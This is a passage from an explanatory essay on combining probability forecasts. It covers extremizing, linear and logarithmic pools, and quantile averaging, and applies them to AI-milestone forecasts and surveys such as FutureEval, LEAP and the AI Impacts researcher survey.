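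If $m$ were calibrated, this would equal $E[m^2]$. Expanding the square shows that it is larger:

$$E[Ym] - E[m^2] = \frac{E[(p_1-p_2)^2]}{4}$$

The right-hand side is positive unless the two forecasters always agree, so $m$ is not calibrated.

The positive gap shows that the mean forecast $m$ is underconfident. Calibrated forecasters are right on average, so $m$ is too. A positive gap also means that $Y - m$, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast, tends to be larger when $m$ is high than when it is low. Events with a high $m$ therefore happen more often than $m$ implies, and events with a low $m$ happen less often.

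Averaging two calibrated forecasts can produce an underconfident one because each forecaster knows things the other doesn't. A calibrated forecaster who says 80% has good reasons. If the other forecaster has never heard those reasons and says 50%, averaging lowers the 80% to 65%, as if not knowing the reasons were evidence against the event.

With more than two forecasters, the gap equals the average variance of the forecasts around their mean. If each forecaster is calibrated, their mean becomes more underconfident as they disagree more.

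Satopää and Ungar show that the best possible aggregate of calibrated forecasts varies from question to question at least as much as the most variable forecaster's probabilities do. Means and medians tend to reduce variation. If several forecasters each say 90% based on different evidence, the combined evidence supports a probability above 90%, but the mean, median and logarithmic pool are all 90%.

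### One coin flip or two

How far the average should move depends on how much of their information the forecasters share. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates this with a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Somebody draws a coin at random, and two forecasters give the probability that it is the two-headed one. Both start at 1/2. Each then sees a flip come up heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1, and both forecasters say 2/3.

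If both forecasters saw the same flip, the right aggregate is still 2/3, because the second forecaster adds no information. If they saw different flips, the odds double twice, from 1:1 to 4:1, and the right aggregate is 4/5. Both forecasters report 2/3 in either case, so no formula that uses only their reports can give the right answer in both.

Readers can also check the Ranjan–Gneiting result by hand in the case with different flips. A forecaster who sees tails knows that the coin is fair and gives a probability of 0%.

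| Flips | How often | Forecasts | Mean | Coin is two-headed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 5/8 | 67% and 67% | 67% | 80% of the time |
| One head, one tail | 1/4 | 67% and 0% | 33% | never |
| Two tails | 1/8 | 0% and 0% | 0% | never |

Each forecaster alone is perfectly calibrated, but the mean of their probabilities is too low after two heads and too high after one head and one tail. Averaging still captures some of the benefit of a second forecaster. The mean has an expected Brier score of 0.139, compared with 0.167 for either forecaster alone and 0.100 for the best possible aggregate.

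### Extremizing

Forecasters try to recover the wasted part by extremizing, which means moving an aggregate probability away from 50%. A common formula raises the odds to a power $a$:

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{a}$$

With $a = 1$ nothing changes. With $a = 2$, a forecast of 2/3 becomes 4/5, which is the right correction for two heads on different flips. For the five benchmark forecasts, $a = 2$ has these effects:

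| Rule | Aggregate | After extremizing with $a = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 60% | 69% |
| Linear pool | 62% | 73% |
| Logarithmic pool | 64% | 75% |

The choice of $a$ now matters more than the choice of average. Suppose that all five people started at 50% and that each then moved on a separate, independent piece of evidence. Their odds should then be multiplied, as in the logarithmic pool with $a = 5$, which gives about 16:1, or 94%. If the five had instead all read the same evidence and differed only through errors of judgment, there would be no reason to go above 64%. The appropriate combined probability can therefore be anywhere from 64% to 94%, depending on how the forecasters arrived at their individual probabilities.

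### The partial-information model

Satopää and colleagues built a model that connects the correction to the overlap. In the model, the information about an event is a large pool of small pieces, some favorable and some unfavorable, and the event happens if their total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of only some of the pieces and gives the correct probability based on that sum. All the forecasters are therefore calibrated, and they disagree only because they have different information.

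In the simplest version, each of $N$ forecasters uses a share $\delta$ of the pool, and any two of them have a fraction $\lambda$ of their information in common. They are then worth as much as

$$K = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\lambda}$$

forecasters with no overlap at all. To get the best aggregate, one converts each probability to a probit (the point on a standard bell curve that has that much probability below it), averages the probits, multiplies the average by

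$$K\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{1-K\delta}}$$

and converts the result back to a probability. Suppose that ten forecasters each use a tenth of the pool and that all of them say 70%:

| Overlap between any two forecasters | Ten forecasters are worth | Best aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 70% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 72% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 84% |
| 20% | 3.6 | 99% |

Adding forecasters helps little once the overlap is large. At 50% overlap, increasing the crowd to a hundred raises $K$ only from 1.8 to 2.0 and the best aggregate only from 84% to 86%. $K$ can't exceed $1/\lambda$, however large the crowd.

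According to Satopää and colleagues, the need for extremizing grows with the number of forecasters, their expertise and their diversity. It shrinks when forecasters collaborate, use the same sources or face a harder problem. They also prove that, in all but trivial cases, moving the average probit forecast slightly away from 50% is more likely to improve it than to make it worse. This result covers only small adjustments, and the ideal correction varies so much from case to case that it is sometimes toward 50%. The proof also assumes that every forecaster is calibrated and that the event has a base rate of 50%, and these assumptions often fail for AI questions.

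### When the aggregate should move toward 50%

Satopää and Ungar give an example in which it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. Extremizing with $a = 2$ would lower this to 16%. But the forecasters have evidence that rain is more likely than usual, so the correction should raise the forecast. If two forecasters both started at 20%, and each moved to 30% on independent evidence, the correct combined odds are

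$$\frac{(0.3/0.7)\times(0.3/0.7)}{0.2/0.8} \approx 0.73$$

which is a probability of 42%. The underconfidence of an average is a pull toward the base rate. Moving away from 50% corrects it only if the base rate is near 50% or the aggregate is on the same side of both.

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) explains the average's pull toward the base rate as double counting. Each forecast includes the base rate, so an average of two forecasts counts it twice when it should be counted once. Removing the extra copy moves the aggregate away from the base rate. But the average also counts shared evidence twice, and removing that extra copy can move the aggregate back toward the base rate.

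In one of their examples, two analysts estimate the chance that the next borrower will default. At first they consider every default rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, so both start with a forecast of 50%. Each then looks at two past loans. The correct forecast after $s$ defaults in $n$ loans is $(s+1)/(n+2)$, so an analyst who saw two defaults says 75% and one who saw one default says 50%.

| Analysts' forecasts | Mean | Correct if they saw four different loans | Correct if they had one loan in common |
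|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 75% | 75% | 83% | 80% |
| 75% and 50% | 62.5% | 67% | 60% |

In the bottom right case, the first analyst saw only defaults, so the loan they both saw must have defaulted. Together they saw three loans, two of which defaulted, so the correct forecast is 3/5. The mean of 62.5% is too high because it counts the shared default twice. Here the aggregate should move toward 50%, even though both analysts are calibrated and the base rate is exactly 50%.

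Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their method on two real datasets. One covered more than a million mortgages that the US lender Fannie Mae acquired in 2007, 8.5% of which defaulted. The other covered about 73,000 used cars, 12.3% of which were defective. In both cases they combined the forecasts of three statistical models trained on the same data. A rule that took account of the base rate and learned its weights from past outcomes was more accurate than the existing methods, including the usual forms of extremizing. This is good evidence for learning the correction from data when there are a million outcomes to learn from, but nobody has close to that many for AI milestones.

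### The Good Judgment Project

Extremizing became popular through the Good Judgment Project, whose researchers recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Most questions were about international politics and economics.

*Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää et al., 2014) analyzes forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events. Its method averages the forecasters' log-odds and multiplies the result by a factor fitted to past outcomes. This aggregate was more accurate than several widely used alternatives. The paper cites a study from the same year by Barbara Mellers and others, which also found that extremizing, or moving the combined probability closer to 0 or 1, can improve aggregate forecasts of international events.

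Jonathan Baron and other project members proposed two reasons for the improvement. First, people have different evidence, as in the coin example. Second, people make random errors. Someone whose best guess should be 97% can err much further downward than upward, so errors pull the mean toward 50%. They do not pull the median this way, so it needs less extremizing than the mean.

These results show that extremizing worked for a large crowd of volunteers who followed different countries and read different news. They don't establish what value of $a$ to use for other crowds, and 69 events is a small sample for estimating $a$.

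The project also found large differences in skill among forecasters. A 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. With differences this large, whom to include in an aggregate may matter more than the formula for combining their forecasts.

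### FutureEval

The clearest recent evidence on which forecasters to include in an aggregate comes from FutureEval, a series of Metaculus tournaments that compare AI forecasting systems (bots) with professional human forecasters. The questions cover many subjects, including politics, economics and technology. Metaculus ranks the bots on questions that the professionals do not answer, forms a team from the top ten, and compares that team with ten professionals on a separate set of questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

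The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bot team's scores since the series began:

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
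| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In summer 2026, the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability only about 0.3% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did. This difference is tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935). A real difference of a few points in either direction could still have gone undetected, since the 95% interval in the spring season ran from about −5 to +2.

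A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. At that score, if the professionals gave the actual outcome 70%, the bots typically gave it about 62%. Every team of 30 or more bots that Wilson tested did worse than the top ten. A median protects only against a minority of bad forecasts, so a team with mostly mediocre members produces a mediocre median forecast.

We can't tell from these scores alone whether extremizing would have helped the large team. Its medians may have been on the correct side of 50% but too close to it, or they may often have been on the wrong side, in which case extremizing would have made them worse. Dropping the weak bots solved the problem without the need to find out which was true.

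Professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten in an individual ranking, yet the team of ten professionals and the team of ten bots were practically tied. The bots apparently gained more from being combined. Under the theory of shared information, this may be because the professionals could read each other's forecasts and comments, at least in the spring season. Each had already absorbed much of what the others knew, so taking the median added less.

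The bot makers' methods suggest that separate information is useful. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that winning bots used about 1.7 different research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others. This is only a correlation, since better developers may also be more willing to pay for extra sources. Most winners also combined several forecasts, corrected the result for calibration and capped it at a minimum and a maximum. A cap counteracts extremizing and limits the loss when a confident forecast is wrong.

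### Whether to extremize AI forecasts

Extremizing is justified when forecasters have different information, but people who forecast AI milestones mostly have the same information. They read the same benchmark results, company announcements and each other's work, and many start from METR's time-horizon trend, as the AI Futures Project did. When experts and superforecasters give similar dates for AGI, much of the agreement may come from these common sources.

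Treating shared evidence as independent can lead to very large errors. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that comes back positive ten times as often for those who have it. One positive test raises the probability of disease to about 1%, and five independent positive tests would raise it to about 99%. But if the other four tests always make the same mistakes as the first, the probability stays at about 1%. Five AI forecasters who extrapolate the same graph are closer to five copies of one test than to five independent tests.

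The overlap may be even larger for teams of AI systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites a Forecasting Research Institute finding that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices, and says nobody has checked whether today's top systems forecast independently. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the concern is reasonable. If several bots mostly repeat a market price, their agreement is no reason to make the combined forecast more extreme than that price. Some developers try to reduce the overlap. Hindustan Times reports that the best systems combine language models from different companies, have them investigate different parts of a question, and let them debate the answer. Investigating different parts gives the models separate information, but they then share it in the debate, so there is less reason to extremize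 their combined forecast.

AI forecasters disagree widely, and some of that disagreement comes from interpreting the same information differently, whereas the partial-information model assumes that all disagreement comes from differences in information. For example, titotal and the AI Futures Project looked at the same 11 METR data points and disagreed about which curve to draw through them. They would probably still have disagreed after sharing everything they knew. Averaging is a sensible response to this kind of disagreement, but the disagreement does not justify a forecast more confident than the average.

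The forecasters may also be overconfident to begin with. If $c$ is their average overconfidence, measured as $E[p^2] - E[Yp]$, the equation for the mean of two forecasts becomes

$$E[Ym] - E[m^2] = \frac{E[(p_1-p_2)^2]}{4} - c$$

Suppose two forecasters each say 80% half of the time and 20% the other half, and that the events they give 80% happen 70% of the time and those they give 20% happen 30% of the time. Then $c$ is 0.03, and their mean is underconfident only if the typical (root mean square) difference between their forecasts is more than about 35 percentage points. If they disagree less than that, the mean is still overconfident, and extremizing would make it worse. This is a serious possibility for AI forecasts, because Metaculus's record on 64 yes-or-no AI questions was compatible with moderate overconfidence as well as with good calibration.

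Extremizing can also move a forecast in the wrong direction when the base rate isn't 50%. In FutureEval's spring 2026 season, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no". For a typical question in such a set, an aggregate of 40% means the evidence makes "yes" more likely than the 33% base rate, but extremizing away from 50% would lower the forecast. For a milestone such as AGI by 2035, people disagree about the base rate, so it is unclear whether moving away from it means raising or lowering the aggregate.

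Too few AI questions have resolved to estimate $a$ precisely from them. With 64 independent questions, all forecast at 30% or 70%, the fitted $a$ would have a standard error of about 0.3, which is too large to tell a crowd that needs no correction from one that needs $a = 1.5$. If the questions are correlated, the estimate is even less precise.

Unnecessary extremizing also makes a forecast less accurate. If 70% is right, extremizing it to 84% with $a = 2$ raises the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.23. If 84% is right, leaving the forecast at 70% raises the expected score by the same amount. For most public AI forecasts, the overlap in information makes extremizing too much the more likely mistake, so the sensible default is to leave the aggregate alone or move it very little. At 90% overlap, even the partial-information model would raise the aggregate of ten 70% forecasts only to 72%.

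A larger correction could make sense for a group whose members were chosen because they know different things. For example, a chip analyst, a hospital purchasing manager and a health regulator might all give a 70% chance that AI will reach a given level of use in hospitals, each for reasons the other two have never heard. The person combining their forecasts could ask for those reasons and check how much they overlap, since no formula can calculate that from the probabilities alone.

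## How averaging changes tail probabilities

For the five moderate forecasts in the benchmark example, the choice of average moved the aggregate by only four percentage points. When probabilities are small, the same choice can make the aggregate several times larger or smaller. Small probabilities matter to anyone preparing for an AI milestone that might arrive years before most people expect it.

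### A rare event

Suppose three forecasters put the chance that AI will reach some milestone within a year at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The table shows the aggregate under each rule and how it shifts when one forecaster changes their estimate.

| Rule | 0.1%, 1%, 20% | Highest rises to 40% | Lowest falls to 0.001% | Lowest falls to 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool (arithmetic mean) | 7.0% | 13.7% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
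| Logarithmic pool (geometric mean of odds) | 1.3% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The arithmetic mean sums the forecasts, and the highest contributes 20 of the 21.1 percentage points. If the other two forecasts were anywhere between 0% and 1%, the mean would still be between 6.7% and 7.3%.

The logarithmic pool responds to relative changes in odds. A drop in one forecast from 1% to 0.1% moves the pool about as far as a rise from 1% to 9%, because each changes the odds roughly tenfold. The pool multiplies forecasters' odds together, so a single forecast of 0% forces it to 0%, unless another forecaster says 100%, which makes the pool undefined.

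Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, finds the logarithmic pool appealing in theory because changing a forecast from 1% to 0.1% barely changes the mean. But he would use it only if extreme forecasts should be taken at face value. A forecast of 0.1% may come from a careful calculation or just mean "I don't expect this".

The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean. In the case described earlier, where one forecaster is right and nobody knows which, it recommends averaging forecasts of 1% and 10% to get 5.5%, rather than using the logarithmic pool's 3.2%.

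The logarithmic score measures how much worse the wrong choice is. Suppose each of the three forecasters above is equally likely to have the correct probability. Someone who states 7.0% can expect a score about 0.07 worse than if they knew which forecaster was right, and someone who states 1.3% can expect a score about 0.13 worse. The mean, 7.0%, gives the best expected score here. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) gives the general result that the linear pool minimizes this average loss.

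The logarithmic pool makes more sense if the low forecasters have evidence that the high one lacks. In either case, a reader who sees an aggregate of 7% should know that nearly all of it comes from one forecaster, whose reasons are worth asking for.

### Two forecasters, two dates

Many AI forecasts are distributions over dates, and there are two ways to average them. Suppose two forecasters give normal distributions, one centered on 2030 and the other on 2050, each with a standard deviation of 4 years.

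Averaging the distributions, a method called the linear pool, means averaging the two probabilities that the milestone will have arrived by each year. For 2030, the probabilities are 50% and practically zero, so the average is 25%.

Quantile averaging takes the mean of the two forecasters' dates at each percentile. Their 10th percentiles are late 2024 and late 2044, so the combined 10th percentile is late 2034. Doing this for every percentile gives a normal curve centered on 2040, again with a standard deviation of 4 years.

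| | Averaging distributions | Averaging quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Mean date | 2040 | 2040 |
| Standard deviation | 10.8 years | 4 years |
| Chance by 2030 | 25% | 0.6% |
| Chance between 2035 and 2045 | 11% | 79% |
| Chance after 2050 | 25% | 0.6% |

The law of total variance explains the gap. If forecaster $i$ has weight $w_i$, mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and $\mu$ is the weighted mean of the $\mu_i$, the variance of the linear pool is

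$$\sigma^2_{\text{pool}} = \sum_i w_i\,\sigma_i^2 + \sum_i w_i(\mu_i-\mu)^2$$

The first sum is the forecasters' own uncertainty, here 16. The second is their disagreement, here 100 because each center is 10 years from 2040. The total variance is 116, so the standard deviation is 10.8 years. Quantile averaging leaves out the disagreement. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), the quantile average of normal distributions is also normal, so it has one peak, while a linear pool can have several. In this example, the linear pool has two, at about 2030 and 2050.

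Quantile averaging gives a 79% chance to a decade that each forecaster considers unlikely. If either forecaster is right, that number is badly wrong.

The logarithmic pool can be applied to date forecasts in two ways, which give different results. Pooling the two density curves gives the same normal curve around 2040 as quantile averaging, and so a 0.6% probability of arrival by 2030. The result is 0.05% if the pool is applied directly to the two probabilities of arrival by 2030.

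A simulation can produce either kind of average. If each run picks one of the two forecasters at random and draws a date from that person's distribution, half the runs use the 2030 forecaster, and the milestone arrives by 2030 in half of those. That gives a probability of 25%, the same as averaging the distributions. The earlier simulation, in which half the runs needed four doublings and half needed eight, was also a linear pool of two views about what the milestone requires.

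A simulation would reproduce quantile averaging by drawing one percentile per run, looking up both forecasters' dates at that percentile and averaging them. Drawing a date from each forecaster independently and averaging the two is an easy mistake, and it shrinks the standard deviation to 2.8 years, which makes the combined forecast narrower than either forecaster's own.

### Keeping or canceling the disagreement

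Epidemiologists face this choice when they combine models of an outbreak, often before there are outcomes to test the methods on. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, argue that the choice should depend on why the forecasts differ. If the forecasts describe different possible futures, their disagreement is real uncertainty, and the linear pool keeps it. Quantile averaging is appropriate when the forecasts are imperfect estimates of the same distribution, because their high and low errors should cancel.

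Suppose the 2030 forecaster thinks that AI will soon automate its own development, while the 2050 forecaster thinks that shortages of computing power will prevent this. Their models differ, and neither implies a date halfway between 2030 and 2050, so the linear pool is the right choice. If they instead use the same model and have each misread the same graph slightly, one too high and one too low, quantile averaging is better.

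Even then, quantile averaging can be far too confident when there are few forecasters. If two noisy views of the same distribution are 20 years apart, the noise must be large, and some of it remains in their average. The standard error of that average is roughly 10 years. Combined with the underlying distribution's standard deviation of 4 years, this gives a standard deviation of 10.8 years again, and the chance of reaching the milestone by 2030 is about 18% instead of 0.6%. With twenty forecasters, ten at each date, the standard deviation would fall to 4.6 years and the chance to 1.5%, but only if their errors were independent, and people who forecast AI from the same few trends probably share many errors.

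The best-known evidence for quantile averaging comes from economics. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) proved that the quantile average has the same mean as the probability average but always has a lower variance. The paper also tested both methods on forecasts of US growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average did better both where the probability average was overconfident and where it was underconfident.

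That is a good reason to use it for economic forecasts, but I don't expect the same reason to apply to forecasts of AI milestone dates. The forecasters in the example disagree by five times their own standard deviation, which economists forecasting next year's growth seldom do, and the two methods differ more as disagreement grows.

The linear pool has the same flaw for dates as for single probabilities. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, proved that if several forecasters are calibrated but give different distributions, their linear pool is overdispersed, meaning its ranges are too wide. The proof uses the fact that an outcome's percentile in the pool is the average of its percentiles in the individual forecasts. If the milestone in the example arrives in 2040, it is at the 99th percentile for the 2030 forecaster and the 1st for the 2050 forecaster, but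 at the 50th in the pool. Averaging pulls percentiles toward the middle whenever forecasters differ, so too few outcomes fall in the pool's tails.

Quantile averaging does not fully solve this problem. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) derives conditions under which quantile averaging is better calibrated than the linear pool, but also shows that it generally fails to turn calibrated forecasts into a calibrated aggregate. *CALQA* (2026) cites one study in which averaged quantiles were overconfident and another, using M4 forecasting competition data, in which averaged ranges were mostly too wide.

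Past outcomes would help settle which averaging method to use. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) covers forecasts of when something will happen, as AI timelines do, and notes that forecasters usually estimate the weights in a linear pool from earlier forecasts and outcomes. Hardly any such data exist for distant AI milestones, so the choice has to rest on a judgment about why people disagree. Much of the disagreement seems to be about how AI research works, as it was between titotal and the AI Futures Project, and this favors the linear pool.

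### How AI Impacts averages its survey

The largest survey of AI researchers uses a linear pool. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability for each milestone they were asked about. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a curve with a long right tail, to each person's three pairs, then averaged the curves. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, calls the result the "aggregate forecast".

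The 2047 date quoted earlier is the year when the averaged probability that machines outperform humans at every task reaches 50%, although people often describe it as the median respondent's date. The averaged probability reaches 10% in 2027.

A minority of respondents can strongly affect the early part of such a curve. Adamczewski reanalyzed the raw answers. The table shows the probabilities that respondents gave for full automation of labor when Grace and colleagues asked about fixed numbers of years.

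| Years ahead | Mean | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0% | 0% | 10% |
| 20 | 12.3% | 2% | 30% |
| 50 | 24.7% | 10% | 60% |

At least half of these respondents gave a 0% chance within ten years. The mean of 6% therefore comes entirely from the others, and the logarithmic pool is 0%. Adamczewski had to cap extreme forecasts to use the logarithmic pool, and the result depended heavily on the cap. When he limited every forecast to between 10% and 90%, the pool roughly matched the arithmetic mean. He considers this cap too severe because the survey itself asked about 10% and 90% chances.

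Averaging dates fails because a few very large answers can dominate the mean. When Grace and colleagues asked how many years it would take for full automation to have a 50% chance, the median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000. Averaging also fails when a forecaster thinks a milestone may never happen, since someone who gives it a 60% chance of ever happening has no 75th percentile to average.

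Adamczewski prefers the median of the respondents' curves, which is the same whether one takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. In every case he plotted, the median curve was more concentrated than the mean curve, with less probability on both very early and very late dates. His final version also merges the questions about tasks and occupations. It reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either of the averaged curves (2110 for tasks and 2843 for occupations). He has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and he considers the mean a reasonable option.

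For the early tail, I think the mean is better than the median, because the median completely discards a minority's view even if that minority might be right. But some of the spread that the mean preserves comes from the wording of the question rather than from disagreement about AI. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to give either years or probabilities. For machines that outperform humans at every task, those who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The mean treats this difference as uncertainty about the future.

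The narrow 95% band around the published curve shows only how precisely the survey measured the average, but readers can mistake it for the range of expert opinion. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph.

### What a median of medians leaves out

Many surveys report only the median of the respondents' median dates, which cannot show differences in tail probabilities. Suppose six forecasters each have a standard deviation of 4 years. Three have median dates of 2039, 2040 and 2041, and the other three have 2030, 2040 and 2050. Both groups have a median of medians of 2040, but the linear pool's probability of arrival by 2030 is 0.7% for the first group and 17% for the second.

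The AGI dates quoted earlier come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey that publishes more than the median forecast. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked 339 experts for 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts of various quantities. They fitted a curve to each expert's answers and combined the curves in a linear pool. The table gives the results for two quantities: the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, and the share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 that will come from drugs discovered with AI.

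| | Work hours, 2030 | Drug sales, 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of experts' medians | 18% | 25% |
| Median of experts' 25th and 75th percentiles | 9% to 28% | 10% to 43% |
| Middle half of experts' medians | 9% to 30% | 10% to 50% |
| Middle half of the linear pool | 7.3% to 34.6% | 8.4% to 53.8% |
| Share of variance from experts' own uncertainty | 53% | 48% |
| Share of variance from disagreement | 47% | 52% |

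The pool's range is the widest because it includes both the experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement. Using the law of total variance, Murphy and colleagues found that the experts' own uncertainty made up 49% of the variance across all such questions, and disagreement made up 51%.

In the example with 2030 and 2050, disagreement made up 86% of the variance. Moving the two centers to 2036 and 2044 splits the variance evenly between disagreement and each forecaster's own uncertainty, as in LEAP. The linear pool then gives a 3.4% chance of arrival by 2030, while quantile averaging still gives 0.6%. The choice of averaging method matters less for LEAP's questions than in the original example, but it can still change a tail probability by a factor of five.

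Murphy and colleagues warn that in the panel's data, everything below an expert's 25th percentile or above the 75th is extrapolated from a fitted curve. A 5% tail probability from the pool therefore depends partly on the shape of that curve, which no expert chose. The researchers also caution that the pool describes the experts' views and may not be the most accurate forecast, because pools of calibrated forecasts are miscalibrated.

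### When the forecasters are overconfident

That last objection assumes each expert is calibrated. If their individual ranges are too narrow, the extra width of a linear pool can be an advantage. Gneiting and Ranjan offer this as a reason linear pools often work well in practice.

How much averaging helps depends on how much of their error the forecasters share. Suppose each forecaster in a large crowd states a standard deviation of 4 years, but the errors in their central dates have a standard deviation of 10 years. The table shows how often the outcome falls within an 80% range, depending on how much of the error variance is common to the whole crowd.

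| Share of error variance in common | One forecaster | Quantile average | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39% | 53% | 86% |
| 90% | 39% | 41% | 51% |

When half the error variance is shared by all the forecasters, the linear pool more than offsets their overconfidence, so its 80% range is somewhat too wide. When 90% is shared, the forecasters cluster around the same wrong date, and averaging can't correct that error. Their small disagreements widen the pool's range only slightly, so it contains the outcome only about half the time.

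Howerton and colleagues describe a way to widen the aggregate when overconfident forecasts cluster together, by dropping the central forecasts and averaging the rest. If the aggregate is too wide, one can drop the outermost forecasts instead, and the median is the extreme case of this trimming. Both adjustments require some idea of whether the forecasters are overconfident, and for AI milestones the evidence usually arrives years after the forecasts are made.

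In late 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website to give 90% ranges for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question asked what percentage of the other participants the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) reports that at most half of the ranges could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be. Readers could have given a range as wide as 0% to 100%, but many gave narrow ranges that didn't overlap.

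An unlucky outcome can't explain such low coverage, because the limit of one half holds for every possible answer. Calibrated people with very different information might occasionally disagree this much, but Carlini found the same overconfidence on all his questions. His result gives reason to doubt the assumption that individual AI forecasters are calibrated, although his respondents were volunteers and LEAP's experts may not be equally overconfident.

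Quantile averaging would be a poor way to combine ranges that fall into two separate groups. If half the readers said 50% to 70% and the other half said 85% to 99%, averaging the endpoints would give 67.5% to 84.5%, a range that lies mostly in the gap between the two groups. A linear pool would keep both groups' ranges and put little probability on the gap.

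## Why AI milestones are harder to check than sports results

Suppose a forecaster gave thousands of teams a 70% chance of winning, and about 70% of them won. The forecaster now gives a 70% chance that AI will reach some milestone by 2030. The long record seems like a strong reason to trust the new forecast, and people make the same argument for prediction markets and simulation methods that have done well on sports.

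A forecaster's record on sports is evidence of how well they forecast an AI milestone if the milestone resembles the games in the ways that cause forecasting errors. Otherwise, the forecaster needs a separate record on AI. Building that record requires many nearly independent outcomes that arrive quickly and that everyone agrees on. Sports leagues produce such outcomes every week, but they are rare in AI.

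### What 70% means for a one-off event

A 70% chance can mean that an event happens in 70% of similar cases. This frequency reading suits basketball, where anyone can count how often teams with a 150-point Elo lead win. A 70% chance can also mean how confident the forecaster is that the event will happen. A forecaster with that confidence should be willing to pay up to 70 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it does. This degree-of-belief reading makes sense even for an event that happens only once.

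Checking calibration requires a group of cases because it compares degrees of belief with frequencies. The difficulty of choosing that group is known as the reference class problem. Every event belongs to many groups, each with its own frequency. To estimate whether an AI system will score 90% on a new benchmark within two years, a forecaster could look at all past benchmarks, only those on which the first scores were below 10%, or only those from the last two years. The narrower groups resemble the new case more closely but contain fewer cases.

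Sports forecasters also have to decide whether to compare a home team missing its best player with all home teams or only with those missing theirs. They have enough games to test which grouping predicts best, but there are too few AI milestones to run that test.

One can also group all of a forecaster's 70% forecasts, whatever their subject. This puts the AI forecast in the same group as the basketball games, but a good average across many subjects can hide large errors in one of them. In Le's Kalshi data, for example, sports prices were fairly well calibrated and politics prices were not, though the comparison is imperfect because the times before closing differed. If a good record in sports doesn't guarantee one in politics on the same exchange, there is little reason to assume it does for AI.

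### Why simple models do well in sports

*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010), the study of markets and simple models mentioned earlier, shows how regular sports are. It examined more than 7,000 professional football games and nearly 20,000 baseball games. Its football model starts from 58%, the share of games home teams had won over 31 years, and adds half the difference between the two teams' shares of wins in their last 16 games. If the home team won 12 of its last 16 and the visitors won 8, the forecast is 58% + (75% − 50%)/2, or about 70%.

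This model ignores injuries, weather and everything else about the game, yet it was nearly as accurate as the Las Vegas betting market. The market's typical error in predicting the final point difference was 13.3 points, and the model's was 0.4 points (3%) larger. Astral Codex Ten gives this gap as 0.4 percentage points, the figure quoted earlier, but it is measured in points on the scoreboard. For the probability of a home win, the root mean squared error was 0.46 for the market and 0.47 for the model, a difference of about 0.01 in the Brier score. Both had a calibration error of about 2 percentage points.

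Salary caps and similar rules are only part of the reason, because the model also stayed within about 0.3 points of the market when a winning team played a losing one. Goel and colleagues found a similar result for the opening revenue of 97 films, which no rule equalizes. A model that used only the numbers of screens and web searches had an error 6% larger than the market's.

There are many films and many games, and the same few facts predict the result of each one. The film model could learn from 96 other films before predicting each one. Goel and colleagues acknowledged the objection that statistical models may need such regularity, and replied that simple models had also matched or beaten experts and markets in forecasting politics. That reply is fair for elections, which repeat every few years, but less reassuring for a milestone that no earlier technology has reached.

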